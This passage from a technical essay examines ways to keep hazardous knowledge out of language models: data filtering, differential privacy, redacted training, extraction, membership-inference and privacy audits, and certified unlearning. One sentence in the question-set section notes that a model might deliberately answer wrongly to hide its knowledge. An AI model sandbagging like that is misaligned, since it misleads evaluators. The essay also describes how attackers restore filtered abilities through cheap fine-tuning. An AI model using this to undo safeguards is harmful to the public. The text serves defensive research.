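As in the medical experiments, filtering had more effect on larger models, because they learn more from data on viruses and so lose more when it is missing. In one test, models predicted the effects of mutations. For viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions only 36 percent as much with filtering as without it. For other proteins, it improved them 99 percent as much.

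But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80, even for a model with 3 billion parameters. That figure does not include the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are in public databases.

The two studies disagree about how durability changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning data to recover, as a share of their original training data, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the larger models learned faster but had more to catch up on. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring recovery as a share of training data, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

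It is also unclear how much more durable document filtering is than removing knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as durable. In the medical experiments, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as one that had gone through a standard unlearning method, though a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The experiments used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so they do not establish which figure a developer should expect.

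Durability probably depends most on whether an attacker can get the deleted text. If a developer deletes every textbook that explains item C, the usual way of solving quadratic equations, anyone can download a few and put the method back. If item A, the 12-digit code, appeared on only one obscure page, an attacker would have to find that page, which would already give them the code.

### A skill that survived

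A recent industry case is less encouraging. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable parameters. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 percent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent.

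The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model still succeeded 81 percent of the time, so it had not lost the skill, though it scored below a rival downloadable model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7 percent.

One reason may be that Moonshot filtered too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company removed security data from two later stages, mid-training (further training on selected text) and reinforcement learning, but kept the general coding tasks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start of pretraining.

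The timing is only part of the explanation, because K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks. Later training without the security data still produced 48 of the 57 points that separate K3 from the unfiltered version. Either ordinary coding practice taught the model most of what it needed, or it taught the model to use what it already knew. In both cases, deleting the obviously relevant text had a limited effect.

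O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, because such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. They do not expect it to suppress tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge. Hacking does not fit neatly into either category. It requires precise knowledge, but much of that is about how programs work, which the model also needs to know to write and repair them. A good programmer who has never read about a particular attack may still notice what a badly written program will do with unexpected input. Moonshot's test also gave the model the source code and a hint, so it did not have to remember the flaw.

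The protein experiments had a similar result. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect. But an attacker could recover part of the lost ability with data the filter allows.

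The underlying problem, according to Rathi and Radford, is that their classifier recognizes text *about* medicine, whereas the ideal filter would remove a different set of tokens, the ones that make a model better at medicine. For item C, a model might work out the method from the rest of algebra, which neither the filter nor DP would stop it from learning.

### Whether differential privacy covers the remainder

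The documents that a filter misses are a more promising target for DP because there are far fewer of them. If Google had first run an algebra filter over VaultGemma's training data, and the filter had missed 1 document in 1,000, about 20 of item C's 20,000 documents would remain.

The basic rule for group privacy gives no limit for 20 records, even for a random code. The method that accounts for random sampling does better. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a model trained without the 20 documents solves a quadratic equation, and let $R$ again be the probability of a training outcome with the documents divided by its probability without them. The calculation for item B, the code in ten sequences, used a form of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that suits very unlikely outcomes. For likelier ones, a tighter form is

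$$p \le p_0 + \sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) \left(\mathbb{E}[R^2] - 1\right)}$$

With VaultGemma's settings and one sequence per document, the average of $R^2$ is about 2.4. If $p_0$ is 10 percent, the documents could raise the success rate to at most 46 percent. The table gives the results for other miss rates and a rough signal-to-noise ratio for what the model could learn from the remaining documents. These are simple, unpublished estimates.

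| Documents the filter misses | Documents left | Limit on the success rate | Signal to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 13% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 46% | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | none | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | none | 42 |
| All (no filter) | 20,000 | none | 420 |

DP therefore limits memorization of the hazardous text that the filter misses, but only if the filter is extremely good. The limit disappears once the filter misses about 33 documents, or 1 in 600. It would also disappear if the program sampled each of the 20 documents seven times, as VaultGemma's sampling allowed.

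The protection in practice is probably much stronger than the bound guarantees. GPT-2 failed to learn an invented fact at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 110, so a private model would almost certainly learn nothing about item C from 20 documents, and perhaps nothing from 2,000. With ordinary training, Wei and colleagues found that a model could learn personal details from just 16 copies of a biography.

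However, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. The document classifier in the medical experiments had an F1 score of 0.941, which combines the share of medical documents that the classifier finds with the share of its selections that are medical. If the two shares were equal, the classifier would miss about 6 percent of medical documents. The same rate would mean 1,200 missed documents for item C. A lower threshold would reduce this number but delete more harmless text.

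A filter's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If it misses a page because the author used unusual words, it will probably miss every copy of that page, and perhaps everything written in the same jargon or in another language. A filter with an average miss rate of 1 in 1,000 could therefore miss one small topic entirely.

For item B, if ten unrelated pages contain the code and the filter misses each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that any page survives is 1 percent, and the chance that two or more survive is only about 1 in 22,000. A single surviving page would have the full protection given to one record, which limits the chance of revealing the code to 1 in 8.5 billion. If the ten pages are near-copies, the filter might miss all of them together, and the limit would then be about 1 in 900,000. Removing duplicates as well as filtering therefore helps, even if neither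 step is perfect.

### Confidentially Redacted Training

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) combined these steps in a method called Confidentially Redacted Training. Its guarantee differs slightly from DP in that it compares a dataset that contains a secret with one where a blank replaces the secret, whereas DP compares a dataset that contains a record with one that lacks it. So an observer may learn that somebody typed a social security number, but not which number it was.

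The method works as follows:

1. Replace every repetition of a sentence with a blank, leaving the first occurrence.
2. Run a detector over the text and blank out the secrets it finds.
3. Run a more cautious detector, which may raise many false alarms but should miss almost nothing.
4. Put every passage that contains a blank or a possible secret into a private set, and the rest into a public set.
5. Alternate between ordinary training on the public set and DP-SGD on the private set.

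If the ordinary detector finds a secret, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that secret is zero, because the model never sees it. If the detector misses the secret but the cautious one flags the passage, the secret has the usual protection of DP-SGD. Averaged over the secrets that might have been in the text, a detector that misses a fraction $\gamma$ of them reduces $\varepsilon$ to

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + \gamma (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right)$$

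At $\varepsilon = 2$, a detector that misses one secret in ten would bring the average down to about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues give an example where $\varepsilon$ falls from 1.0 to 0.12. (The formula alone gives 0.16, but the detector also reduces $\delta$, and they seem to have exchanged that gain for a smaller $\varepsilon$.)

The average is a questionable measure for hazards. If the detector misses a hundred of a thousand dangerous codes, each of those hundred still has an $\varepsilon$ of 2, and an attacker may need only one of them. As usual, the protection is also weaker for several missed secrets taken together. For item C, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the group's $\varepsilon$ from 40,000 to 40, which still guarantees nothing by itself. The definition also does not really suit item C, because it treats a secret as a continuous run of tokens that can be blanked out.

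The method depends most on the cautious detector. A secret that both detectors miss goes into the public set, where the model trains on it without noise. The average guarantee adds the probability of this to $\delta$. If the cautious detector misses 1 secret in 1,000, the limit for a 12-digit code such as item A can be no better than about 1 in 1,000, however much noise the developer adds to the private set. If no nearly perfect detector is available, Zhao and colleagues recommend running DP-SGD on everything after the redaction, which brings back all the drawbacks of private training.

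They tested the method on two collections of customer-service dialogues, one of them simulated, with secrets such as phone numbers and addresses. They also inserted ten canaries containing random six-digit numbers, 20 times each. The canaries' exposure stayed near zero even when the detector missed half of the secrets, probably in part because removing repeated sentences would reduce the 20 copies of each canary to one. The redacted version of GPT-2 predicted text nearly as well as one trained without protection.

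An earlier method, selective differential privacy, did much worse in the same test. It adds noise only where a detector has found something sensitive, so secrets the detector misses have no protection. When the detector missed any secrets, the canaries were about as exposed as in ordinary training.

A developer might adapt redacted training to hazards by using the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The developer could delete the documents that the classifier rejects, use DP-SGD for those that the keyword list flags but the classifier clears, and train normally on the rest. These groups would make up about 5, 4 and 91 percent of the documents in the final phase of the *Deep Ignorance* training data, so the model could learn most subjects without noise. But the keyword list would have to serve as the cautious detector, and the model would train normally on a dangerous page that contains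 only one of the list's terms.

### Protecting a list of secrets

In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) assume that the developer knows more. Their example is a trading company that wants to train a coding assistant on its own programs without revealing one team's trading algorithm to another. The company lists its secrets and, for each one, marks every training example that contains it.

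For each secret, the company states how likely an attacker would be to guess it without the model, and how high that probability may rise with the model. This takes less noise than hiding whether the secret was in the data. Less important secrets can have looser limits.

The main difficulty is that the most frequent secret determines how much noise the whole training run needs. The method therefore gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how often it is used in training. An optimization program maximizes the total weight while capping the combined weight of the examples that contain any one secret. The developer then adds just enough noise to meet every limit.

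To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on scientific abstracts and treated 100,000 rare words as secrets, each appearing in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. They assumed that an attacker had a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing a word, and allowed this to rise to between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. Compared with weighting all abstracts equally, their weighting reduced the necessary noise by a factor of about eight and the model's loss by about 7.5 percent.

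This would suit item B, which is hard to guess and appears in several places, but only if the developer has found all ten sequences. An unmarked copy would add to what the model learns without counting towards the limit. Ganesh and colleagues say that identifying the secrets and the examples that contain them may be the hardest part of using their method, and they leave it to future work.

The method makes more sense when the surrounding text is valuable and the secret is hard to cut out, since a developer who has found every copy of a code can delete it. For example, a set of vaccine papers might contain a dangerous finding that experts can locate only roughly, because the evidence for it is spread across the methods, results and discussion. The experts could mark the papers instead of the exact words, and the model could still learn what the papers share with the rest of the literature.

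Neither paper reports a test on hazardous knowledge. The experiments with personal details and rare words show that the methods can protect short, distinctive strings. A dangerous finding in a set of vaccine papers would be harder to protect, because the model might infer it by combining papers that nobody marked.

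## Measuring what the trained model retains

Filters miss pages and searches miscount copies, so a developer cannot be sure in advance what a model will retain. Testing the finished model helps, but it gives only a lower bound on memorization. If a tester extracts item A, the 12-digit code, the model retains at least that much, but if the tester fails, someone with a better prompt may still succeed. DP gives an upper bound on how much one record can influence the model. That bound holds for every prompt, but it may be far above what the model learned.

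### Extraction tests

An extraction test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. The tester usually has the model choose its likeliest token at each step, so each passage simply passes or fails. This underestimates what an attacker could extract, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability $p$, the number of attempts that gives a 90 percent chance of at least one success is

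$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{2.3}{p}$$

At $p$ = 1 in 1,000, a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but an attacker would need only about 2,300.

A tester who knows the secret and can see the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of the model producing it without sampling. For item A, the tester gives the model the text before the code and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the code's twelve digits. A model that never saw the code should give about $10^{-12}$. A result of one in a million would be a million times higher, but a thousand samples would almost certainly still miss the code.

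VaultGemma's DP guarantee limits the probability that the model gives a code found in only one training record to about 1 in 8.5 billion, averaged over the possible outcomes of training. At most about 1 training run in 8,500 could therefore produce a model that gives the code with a probability of at least one in a million. A tester who found such a model would have reason to doubt the guarantee, and should suspect that the code was in more records than anyone had counted or that the training software had a bug.

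The choice of prompt is harder to deal with. One approach is to have a program search for the shortest prompt that makes the model output the secret. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, use such a measure, dividing the length of the secret by the length of the prompt. If a four-token prompt produces a 12-token code, the ratio is 3, and most of the information must have come from the model. If the prompt has to be as long as the code, it may contain the code in another form. The search can miss a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio is still a lower bound.

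A test that asks a question in only one direction can miss what a model has retained. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted into their training data included chats between users with invented usernames and assigned personalities. A model did little better than chance when it was given a username and had to choose among ten personalities, but when it was given the personality instead, it produced the right username up to 34 percent of the time for chats with 64 copies in the data.

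The result also depends on which passages are tested. Google found no memorization in about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data, but other researchers found some when they tested passages that occur repeatedly on the web.

### Comparing likelihoods

A high probability does not prove memorization, because some text is easy to predict. The tester can correct for this by comparing the model with a reference model that never saw the text. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, argue that the choice of reference decides what counts as memorization. They split a dataset into two halves, train a model on each, and calculate for every token

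$$\text{advantage} = \log p_{\text{target}} - \log p_{\text{reference}}$$

Anything a model can learn from either half cancels out, leaving only what the target model learned from its own half. This suits item A, since only one half can contain the code, but not item C, the usual method of solving quadratic equations. Each half would contain about 10,000 explanations of that method, so the advantage could be close to zero even if both models could solve any such equation.

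Testers rarely have a reference model that differs from the target only in the text under test. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close by using OLMo 2 1B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's training data and their order. The researchers matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which one of each pair to insert. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training in the original order, replacing 0.135 percent of the tokens with the chosen documents. The institute's own model served as the reference.

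The test used 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document in each pair inserted into the training data once and the other left out. That single exposure raised the average log-likelihood by 0.0221 per token relative to the left-out document, which made each token about 2 percent more likely on average. The effect was small but consistent, with the inserted document gaining more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. After the later training that turns the model into an assistant, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

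However, an average over a whole document is a poor measure of whether a model has memorized a short secret. Suppose item A is in a 1,024-token passage and the model memorizes the code perfectly. The log-likelihood of the code rises from −27.6 (the logarithm of one in a trillion) to zero, but averaged over the passage, the gain is only 0.027 per token, hardly more than the ordinary effect of seeing a document once. A tester should therefore score only the twelve digits, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do with names, phone numbers and other sensitive details.

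### Membership inference

Membership inference tests measure only how well one can tell whether a text was in the training data. The usual score runs from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Wei and colleagues ran four standard tests on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the best of the four scores in each case.

| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
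|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These tests could hardly detect a text that appeared once, but almost never missed one that appeared 64 times. None used a reference model. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to find out how much reference models would help. Even with 128 reference models for each attack, the score stayed below 0.7 for models trained once through the usual amount of data.

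The score also hides how often a test raises false alarms. Two other numbers make this visible: the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of training texts that the test catches, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. With their nearly ideal reference model, Banaei and colleagues reached a score of 0.767 for documents inserted once. But when they set the threshold for an FPR of 1 percent, they caught only 3.8 percent of those documents. For scientific papers alone, they caught 6 percent of those with one copy, 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight. (The figures for repeated papers are rough, since they come from about 100 pairs each.)

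Detecting that a text was in the training data does not mean it can be extracted. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of the 713, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. A positive detection result may therefore come from many tiny changes in probability that would not help someone recover the text.

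The main advance of 2026 concerns fine-tuning. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize how a model's predictions change on texts used to fine-tune it. They could generate unlimited labelled examples by fine-tuning models themselves, since they then knew which texts were used. On models and datasets it had not seen, the classifier had an average score of 0.908 and caught 37.5 percent of training texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method. But it needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so it does not help with pretraining data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found that current attacks on pretraining data still have limited success, at least on the Pythia and OLMo models.

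Near-copies complicate the results further. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles. They set a membership test to a 1 percent false-alarm rate, then applied it to articles that were not in the training data but had near-copies there. The test flagged 99.7 percent of these articles as training data. This would be a serious error in a copyright case, where the exact article matters, but it is close to the right answer for hazards, because a near-copy of a dangerous page usually contains the same dangerous information.

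By contrast, when the training data contained only reworded versions of an article, the test flagged about 10 percent of such articles, at a threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms. The experiment with paraphrased biographies suggests that a model can learn a dangerous fact from reworded pages, and a membership test on the original page would usually miss this.

### Turning a membership test into an audit

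A membership test can also check a DP guarantee. Let $S$ be the set of all models for which the test answers that a certain canary was in the training data. If the canary was there, the probability that training produces a model in $S$ is the TPR. If it was not, the probability is the FPR. The definition of DP then requires

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \text{FPR} + \delta \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

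At $\varepsilon = 2$, for example, no test with a false positive rate of 1 percent can detect more than about 7.4 percent of canaries. If a test detects more, the guarantee is false, probably because of a bug.

The result depends on how easy the canaries are to detect. Developers have often used random text, but Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, built canaries that a model reacts to more strongly. Each consists of an ordinary opening followed by a single secret token. In the most effective version, the secret is a new token that occurs nowhere else in the data, so any change in its probability must come from the canary. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, without DP, and caught 49.6 percent of these canaries at an FPR of 1 percent. Since $\delta$ is negligible here,

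$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{0.496}{0.01} \approx 3.9$$

The audit's figure of 3.9 is only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, and ordinary training has no finite $\varepsilon$. With random canaries, the true positive rate was 4.2 percent and the same formula gives a lower bound of 1.4, even though the model and training method were the same.

The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error. If the test used 500 inserted canaries and 500 others, as the paper's audits of private models did, an FPR of 1 percent is only five false positives. With 95 percent confidence, the true FPR could be as high as 2.3 percent and the true TPR as low as 45 percent, which reduces the lower bound to about 3.0. The formula also assumes a separate training run for each canary. For private models, Panda and colleagues used a method that gives a valid bound from one run.

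For GPT-2 fine-tuned with DP at $\varepsilon = 4$, that method gave a lower bound of about 1. The true privacy loss for the worst possible record was therefore between 1 and 4, assuming the training software worked correctly. Random canaries gave a lower bound of about zero for the same guarantee. The method could not have shown a very high value, since even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have proved only that $\varepsilon$ was at least 2.99.

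These audits also needed favourable conditions. The program used each canary about 100 times. The lower bound fell to zero either when it used each canary only about once or when the model learned to predict every token of the canary, as in pretraining, instead of only the secret. VaultGemma's training used each sequence about four times and taught the model to predict every token, so the same audit would probably give a lower bound of zero, whether or not the guarantee was sound.

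Better canaries may narrow the gap. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) raised a language model's temperature to make it write unusual emails for use as canaries. Nearly incoherent emails were the easiest to detect, but somewhat more natural ones were easier to extract, so a developer who wants to know about both risks needs both kinds. Because the canaries contain nobody's real data, the developer can also repeat them to test group privacy, which is what matters for item B, the code in ten sequences. However, when many canaries are used in one run, they interfere with each other. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reduces this problem but reports that audits based on one run are still weaker than those based on several.

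### Equal guarantees, different memorization

The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that it is unsafe to test one private model thoroughly and then rely on the same $\varepsilon$ for the next. They fine-tuned language models many times, varying the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate (the size of each step), and adjusted the noise each time to keep $\varepsilon$ the same. They discarded models that had not learned their task well.

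In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on profiles of invented authors at $\varepsilon = 8$, then asked it which genre each author wrote in. It answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly with some settings but retained very little with others. The differences between settings tended to be larger for bigger models and larger $\varepsilon$.

This is consistent with the guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 8$, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by almost 3,000, and rewording had put each author's genre in several records. A genre is also much easier to guess than a 12-digit code. Both results were well within what DP allows, so knowing $\varepsilon$ was not enough to predict which one would occur.

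Higher learning rates increased memorization the most, followed by more steps and then larger batches. Developers make these same changes to get a better model from a fixed privacy budget. For the same total computation, a larger batch with fewer steps led to less memorization.

Hu and colleagues also audited their models with the canaries that Panda and colleagues had designed. The audited $\varepsilon$ barely correlated with how much the models memorized (−0.13). Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the audit was too weak or the two quantities are unrelated. Either way, a developer should test for the kind of information that matters in the model that will be released, rather than rely on its canary score.

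### Knowledge spread over many texts

A canary is usually one text or exact copies of one, so its test measures only what the model learned from that text. In Item C, each of the 20,000 explanations adds a little, and removing any one of them would make no noticeable difference. A membership test could therefore fail to detect any of the explanations, even if the model solved quadratic equations easily.

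Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had not inserted in the training data still became more likely by 0.0421 per token, apparently because the model had trained on thousands of other papers. That is nearly twice the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. This shared gain may be what matters for a hazardous subject, but a test that compares matched papers is designed to remove it.

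Pooling evidence from many documents does not solve the problem. With the reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. For item C, this could confirm that algebra textbooks were in the training data, but not that the model could use them.

A more suitable canary would be an invented method. A developer could make up an arbitrary calculation, have people or models explain it in 20,000 different ways, and add the explanations to the training data. The developer could then test the finished model on new examples of the calculation. If the model succeeded, that would show that 20,000 explanations are enough to teach a method under that training procedure. If it failed, the result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a real method is connected to other things the model has learned and may be easier to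 learn.

### Question sets

For a real hazardous field, developers usually test proxy knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP-Bio, because a complete exam on the dangerous knowledge would itself be hazardous.

Such a test can overstate a model's ability if the questions have leaked into the training data. Wei and colleagues found that training on exam questions raised scores on those questions but mostly did not help with new ones from the same exam. A high score might also reflect textbook knowledge that falls well short of the ability to carry out a procedure.

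A question set can also miss knowledge that a model has. When Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions into the training data and then tested the model on them in a fill-in-the-blank format, it did worse than on questions it had never seen, and inserting more copies lowered its performance further. A model might also refuse to answer or choose the wrong option on purpose, and a tester who looked only at the score would mistake this for ignorance.

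A model can also score near chance while knowing a few of the answers. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25 percent on average. A score of 27 percent is within the normal range of luck, but it is also the expected score for a model that knows 27 answers and guesses the rest. The overall score cannot rule out that one of those 27 is the critical step in a dangerous procedure.

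Scores on proxy questions may also be only weakly related to the hazard. A model could fail a biology exam and still recite a code like item A, memorized from a single page, or it could pass the exam without knowing any rare detail. Proxy questions are therefore better suited to dangers that depend on a broad understanding of a field.

### Which tests to use for each item

If the developer used DP, the canary audit should come first. If the audit's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ were above the stated value, the guarantee would be wrong and the limits calculated from it would be invalid. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the developer can then test each item.

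| Item | Tests, in order | What a pass would justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| A, a code in one sequence | Compare the code's probability with that of a million random codes in the same place, then search for prompts that produce it | These tests did not reveal the code |
| B, a code in ten sequences | Do the same for all ten contexts, ask for the code in new words, then test canaries with ten copies | These tests did not reveal the code, and the model rarely retains similar codes with ten copies |
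| C, a method in 20,000 documents | Set newly generated equations in several formats, give worked examples, then try to retrain the ability | The model did not show the ability under these conditions |

For item A, passing the tests is most valuable in combination with DP. If the code was in only one record, VaultGemma's limit of 1 in 8.5 billion also applies to prompts that nobody tried. Without DP, the developer can only report which prompts failed to extract the code. The developer also has to know the code to run these tests, and has to use canaries instead for unknown codes. If the developer inserts 1,000 random codes into the training data once each and cannot extract any of them, the extraction rate for similar codes is probably below 0.3 percent under the same attack.

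For item B, the canaries should include identical passages and different texts that contain the same code, since a model may retain one better than the other. A pass would not apply to a code that the program had sampled 70 times. With DP, the developer could add the calculated limit of about 1 in 900,000, but only if the count of ten is correct.

Membership tests are of little use for item C, and DP adds no limit. Testing with new equations at least rules out memorized answers. If the model solves none of 1,000, its success rate with those prompts is probably below 0.3 percent. The attempt to retrain the ability is a relearning test, which developers also use to check unlearning. In a hazardous field, the developer would have to replace the equations with proxy questions, and a pass would apply only to the proxy knowledge.

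## Verifying that a model has unlearned something

Developers sometimes discover only after training that a model knows something dangerous. The data filter may have missed a page, or an expert may point out a hazard nobody had listed. Retraining from scratch without the dangerous data would fix this, but it could cost as much as the first training run. Machine unlearning aims to get the same result for less money by changing the finished model. The standard of success is a retrained reference, meaning a model trained from scratch without the deleted data.

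### Certified unlearning

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned this standard into a definition modelled on differential privacy (DP). Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $x$ the record to delete and $M$ the procedure that removes it from the model. The procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record $x$ in it and every set $S$ of possible models,

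$$\Pr[M(A(D), D, x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody who examines the model can tell with any confidence whether the developer trained on $x$ and then removed it, or never used it at all.

Guo and colleagues show that a simpler requirement, that the parameters end up close to those of a retrained model, is not enough. In their example, each record affects its own weight in a simple linear model, and that weight is exactly zero if the record was absent. A removal procedure that shrinks the weight from 5 to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the record was in the training data. Certified removal therefore usually needs random noise to hide what the procedure leaves behind.

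*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition but gives the removal procedure only the model, the records to delete and a small summary of the training data, not the data themselves. Suppose the model is just the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5, and the summary is the number of records. To delete the 9, the developer multiplies 5 by three, subtracts 9 and divides by two. The result is 3, exactly the average of 2 and 4, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero. The original average was not differentially private, since a single huge number could have moved it by any amount. A developer can therefore unlearn a record perfectly without having protected it during training.

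A model trained with DP needs no removal procedure. The DP guarantee already makes a model trained with a record statistically close to one trained without it, so doing nothing satisfies the definition of unlearning. VaultGemma meets this definition for any one training sequence, with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. If someone asked Google to delete item A, the 12-digit code in one sequence, Google could leave the model unchanged, and the probability of it giving the code would still be at most 1 in 8.5 billion.

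That is much better than many certificates would offer. In several of their experiments, Guo and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$. For item A, these values would give a limit of about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from $\delta$, even though $\varepsilon$ is smaller than VaultGemma's. This limit may be acceptable to somebody who wants a photograph removed from an image classifier, but it is a poor guarantee for a secret that nobody could guess.

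### How many records a model can unlearn

Leaving the model unchanged gives a weaker guarantee as the number of records to delete grows, because the developer has to rely on group privacy. The basic group rule gives only a weak guarantee for the ten sequences of item B, and none for the 20,000 documents of item C. Huang and Canonne (2023) prove in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that the guarantee weakens by the same formula when deletion requests arrive separately, at least for procedures that leave the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete.

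A developer could add more noise during training to cover more deletions, but the model would get worse. Sekhari and colleagues call the number of records that a developer can delete before the loss on new data rises too much the deletion capacity. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, Huang and Canonne show that the capacity of methods that keep nothing except the model is proportional to

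$$\frac{n \, \varepsilon \, \alpha}{\sqrt{d \log(1/\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training records, $d$ the number of parameters and $\alpha$ the rise in loss that the developer will accept. They also prove that no such method can do better, apart from constant factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the number of deletions, and so does quadrupling the number of parameters.

Unlearning can do better than DP if it uses the records it has to delete. DP adds noise in advance to hide any group of $m$ records. Sekhari and colleagues wait for the deletion request, estimate how far the deleted records moved the parameters, reverse that change, and add only enough noise to cover the error in the estimate. For $m$ deletions out of $n$ records, the error is on the order of $m^2/n^2$, which is a millionth when the request covers a thousandth of the data. The deletion capacity then shrinks with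 the fourth root of the number of parameters $d$ instead of the square root. With a million records and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, this allows about 100,000 deletions instead of 10,000.

*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) goes further, with a method whose capacity does not shrink as the number of parameters grows. However, this result applies to deleted data that resemble the rest of the dataset, and a rare hazardous page may not. Guo and colleagues noticed the same difficulty with handwritten 3s and 8s. The digits that required the largest corrections were oddly shaped, while typical ones were easy to remove. They suggest that a model tends to memorize the details of unusual examples, which makes their influence harder to undo.

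### What large models lack

The estimate in these methods relies on the shape of the loss. With a strongly convex loss, there is a single lowest point, and retraining without a record moves that point slightly. Guo and colleagues estimate the new position with one Newton step, which divides the deleted record's gradient by the curvature of the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + H^{-1} \Delta$$

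Here $\Delta$ is the gradient of the deleted record's loss, including its share of a penalty on large weights. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the loss on the remaining data curves in every pair of directions. The developer adds random noise to the loss during training to hide the remaining error, and has to retrain when the running total of that error exceeds a fixed limit.

A language model's loss has many valleys, and retraining without one document could end up in a different one, so the proof no longer applies. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses among the cases their method does not support. The computation would also be impossible in practice. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, which would take up about 4 million terabytes. Inverting it by the standard method would take around $10^{27}$ operations, about 3,000 times as many as Google needed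 to train VaultGemma.

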